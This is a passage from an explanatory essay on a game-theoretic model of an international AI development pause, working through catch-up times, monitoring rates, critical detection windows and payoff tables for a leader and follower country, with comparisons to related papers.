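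The follower can advance in two ways when it is not pausing. It does its own research, and it picks up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Suppose the leader has stopped with a lead of G, measured on a scale of capability. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. The time it needs to catch up is then

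catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The ratio δG/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion contributes four times as much as the follower's own research and closes 13.3% of the gap each month, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer.

This formula holds the speed of the follower's own research constant. In the full model, that research speeds up as chips accumulate and AI systems begin to help with it, so Gan calculates the catch-up time numerically. The takeoff model comes from a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan takes two assumptions from the AI Futures Project, the six-month lead and a catch-up time of 12 months at the start of the pause, and chose the rate of diffusion to fit them.

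If the follower waits a year before secretly resuming its programme, it catches up in 8.61 months. If it waits two years, it catches up in 5.74 months, because it has more chips by then and the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

A fixed standard for detection can therefore become inadequate. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find a violation within a year, which is just fast enough at the start. A follower that begins cheating at month 12 can overtake the leader before month 21. If inspectors discover the cheating after ten months, at month 22, they have met the treaty's standard but are too late to prevent the follower from overtaking the leader.

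### When cooperation is worth its cost

To find out whether the countries would keep such an agreement, Gan assigns a payoff to each outcome. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and sole control over advanced AI is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half of that control. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe removes the value of survival and control, but these deductions still apply.

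| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

For example, a successful breakout yields 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and a mutual pause yields 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause.

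Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a country that was cheating, and let w be the response window in months. With the constant detection rate used earlier for hidden sites, a violator escapes throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

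2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

This means that the chance of escape can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Taking logarithms gives the monitoring rate needed for deterrence:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

The countries need a rate of 0.0319 findings a month if the window is 12 months, and twice that if it is six months.

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Gan assumes that each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, deterrence requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

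| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains by avoiding a race. At month 24, the payoff is 0.70 from cooperation and 1.0 from a race.

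Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. If each country expects the other to race, racing is still its best choice, no matter how good the monitoring is.

### What moves the date

The calculation so far assumes that the leader can restart its programme as soon as it learns of a violation. In practice restarting would take some time, which Gan subtracts from the catch-up time. The next table shows the last month in which the countries would still cooperate during a planned 36-month pause.

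| Cost of monitoring | No delay | 1-month delay | 2-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | never | never | never |

(The figure of 31.8 marks the end of the model's range. After that, the leader's scheduled restart comes before the follower could catch up.)

At the baseline cost, each additional month the leader needs to respond shortens the agreement by about four months, because the catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause.

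The kind of restriction also affects the delay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers which agreements would least advantage the first country to defect. If an agreement relies on rules built into chips, a country that has secretly learned to disable those rules can advance while its rival is still working out how to do the same.

Safety research can extend the agreement. In Gan's baseline, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the treaty requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and inspectors verify it, a 36-month pause carries about a third less risk in the simulation. Gan applies that reduction to the assumed 10% risk of catastrophe under cooperation, which lowers it to 6.8%. The payoff from cooperation then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so the countries will pay for more monitoring and have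 less reason to cheat. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. This gain disappears if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

The result also depends on how fast the chip stock grows. If it doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A proposal from October 2026, which its supporters call a "hardwired pause", would stop production of chips that can train new models. Two supporters explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would instead make chips that can only run existing models. Old training chips would gradually go out of use, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of the same group. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast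 training becomes more efficient.

In Gan's model, the catch-up time stops falling if the follower's research capacity stops growing, so this proposal would remove the cause of the problem. But it would have to take effect quickly. Such chips are expected to take two years or more to develop and test, and if ordinary chip production continued during that time, the window in Gan's example would already be too short by the time they were ready.

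### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

In Gan's example, weak monitoring is enough to deter violations. At the start of the pause, inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching a violation within 12 months and would need about 31 months on average to find one. Deterrence still works because getting caught cuts a violator's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, while escaping detection gains it only 0.7 over cooperation.

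But if a country tries to break out anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time. It might try because its leaders value control over AI more than the other side realised, or because they overestimate their chance of escaping. That risk might be acceptable in an agreement meant to keep two rivals in balance, but it is far too high if one successful violation could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

To keep the chance of a successful breakout below some level β, the monitoring rate has to satisfy

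m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

For a 10% chance that a breakout succeeds and a 12-month window, this gives 0.192 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. At Gan's prices, that rate would cost each country about 5.2, but cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race. The most monitoring that the countries would pay for gives inspectors a 49% chance of catching a breakout that starts on the first day. To reduce the breakout's chance of success to 10%, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by a factor of about 3.5, or governments would have to value the agreement much more highly.

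Finding the violation would not be enough either, because in Gan's model the other country responds by resuming its own programme, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. The model does not include a response, such as sabotage, that stops the violator's run.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in Gan's model initially gets 81% of its progress through diffusion from the leader, and its own research is equivalent to using only 1.7% of the leader's compute. A follower with stronger research of its own would close the gap sooner, because that research does not fade as the gap narrows.

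| Rival | Window at the start (months) | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, half the leader's compute, no diffusion | 6.0 | never begins |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | never begins |
| Equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never begins |
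| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

If two countries are equally capable, a violator takes the lead on its first day, so no amount of monitoring could catch it before then. Gan therefore asks how large a lead the violator would need for a decisive advantage. The table gives this lead in months of progress at full speed. If a six-month lead is enough, the countries cannot begin to cooperate at the baseline monitoring cost.

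These results are a problem for a pause between the United States and China late in Plan A, when, by Tom Davidson's figures, China would own more than half as much active compute as the United States. Gan calculates that a leader facing a follower with half its compute and no diffusion needs a lead of at least 7.3 months for an agreement to begin, or 11.6 months if the follower has equal compute. Halving the monitoring cost would make an agreement possible with any of the followers in the table.

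Response time also depends on the rules about where each country stops. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal for a pause modelled on the Iran nuclear deal, mentions the option of letting lagging companies catch up to the leader before they stop. This might make the agreement more attractive to them, but it would remove the gap that gives the leader time to respond.

A country's expected share of control also affects its decision. If the leader expects 55% of control instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and cooperation ends at month 10.8. If the leader expects 45%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7.

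### Whether the leader would really restart

Deterrence in the model depends on the follower believing that the leader will resume its programme after a violation. Gan's condition for deterrence is that restarting must have a higher payoff than waiting, as it does in the example, where racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to a violation out of their survey of verification methods, so they do not give such a condition.

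The condition fails if a race is too dangerous. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, racing is worth less to the leader than waiting once the chance of catastrophe from a race exceeds about 53%. The leader would then prefer to let the follower win, and a follower that knew this would not fear detection.

This problem appears when Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from his simulation, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible immediately, but the countries have less to gain by cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The result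 of 18.9 months therefore depends on a moderate level of risk that Gan chose for the example.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike is, because the victim can retaliate. In the paper's model of an AI race, a country cannot reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by waiting, since its rival may cause one anyway, so the expected damage does not affect its decision whether to go ahead.

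Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about high risks. They model two firms that can race or keep pace with safety research, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race no matter how quickly each can see what the other is doing. When the risk is high enough, both can keep to the slower pace no matter how long a violation stays hidden. At intermediate risk, they can cooperate only if a violation is detected within a certain time. This independent model supports the idea of a critical window, although it assumes a constant delay before a violation becomes visible.

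The two models disagree about high risks because Gan assumes that a successful breakout always benefits the violator more than cooperation would. But a violator would suffer from a catastrophe too. In Gan's example, if a breakout's own chance of causing a catastrophe were above 34%, the violator would benefit less from it than from cooperation, and nobody would need to be deterred. The worst situation for an agreement is therefore when a government thinks it could safely advance alone but expects a race to be so dangerous that its rival would not dare to start one.

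### Other assumptions behind the dates

Gan treats the follower as having won once it passes the point where the leader stopped. This assumption may be wrong even within the model. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, in month 39.6. The temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before then, for example to gain a military advantage.

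The leader could also cheat. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that response time shrinks as the leader's chips accumulate, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

The model uses a single monitoring rate and assumes that every finding is true. But a violator can choose the route that inspectors watch least, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the overall chance of detection at about the chance for the weakest route. A false finding could also restart the race. If the chance of one were 1% a month, about 30% of 36-month pauses would end by mistake. That would reduce the gain from cooperation from 1.5 to roughly 1.05, and the countries would fund less monitoring.

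Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If governments gave the loss of secrets the same weight as those resources, the total would double and cooperation could not begin.

Faster detection may not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms decide separately when to stop, and each suspects that the other may never stop. Faster detection can at first make cooperation harder, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still. Gan avoids this problem by having both countries stop together, but governments negotiating a pause might not manage that.

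The estimated reduction in risk from a pause depends on what happens after one country reaches the most advanced stage. If reaching it ends the danger from the other country's programme, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other programme continues to the same stage, the pause lowers it only from 99% to 79%.

Gan acknowledges that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative and that the model covers one round of decisions at a time. The prospect of renewing the agreement could make cooperation easier. The paper has no known published reply yet.

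### From a capability pause to a compute cap

Gan models a pause in AI capability rather than a limit on FLOP. Under a FLOP cap, every country may train new models up to the same level, so the parties resemble Gan's equal rivals more than a leader and a follower. The other countries can respond while a violator performs the remaining computation needed to reach the danger level. If the violator can finish that computation in less than the critical window, the countries have no reason to begin the agreement.

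In Gan's model, the follower secretly resumes its whole programme, so it benefits from every chip it has added. Under a cap, growth in the declared chip stock would shorten the response window in the same way for an open breakout, but not for a covert programme whose hidden stock cannot grow.

Better algorithms have the same effect for the covert programme as more chips. If algorithmic progress lowers the danger level threefold each year, the time the violator in the earlier example would need to reach it with 10,000 hidden H100s would fall from 289 days to 96 after one year and 32 after two. With Gan's payoffs and monitoring cost, the window would become too short for cooperation after three and a half months. The parties would have to increase their monitoring rate ninefold to keep deterring this violator for two years, whereas in Gan's example they only have to double it.
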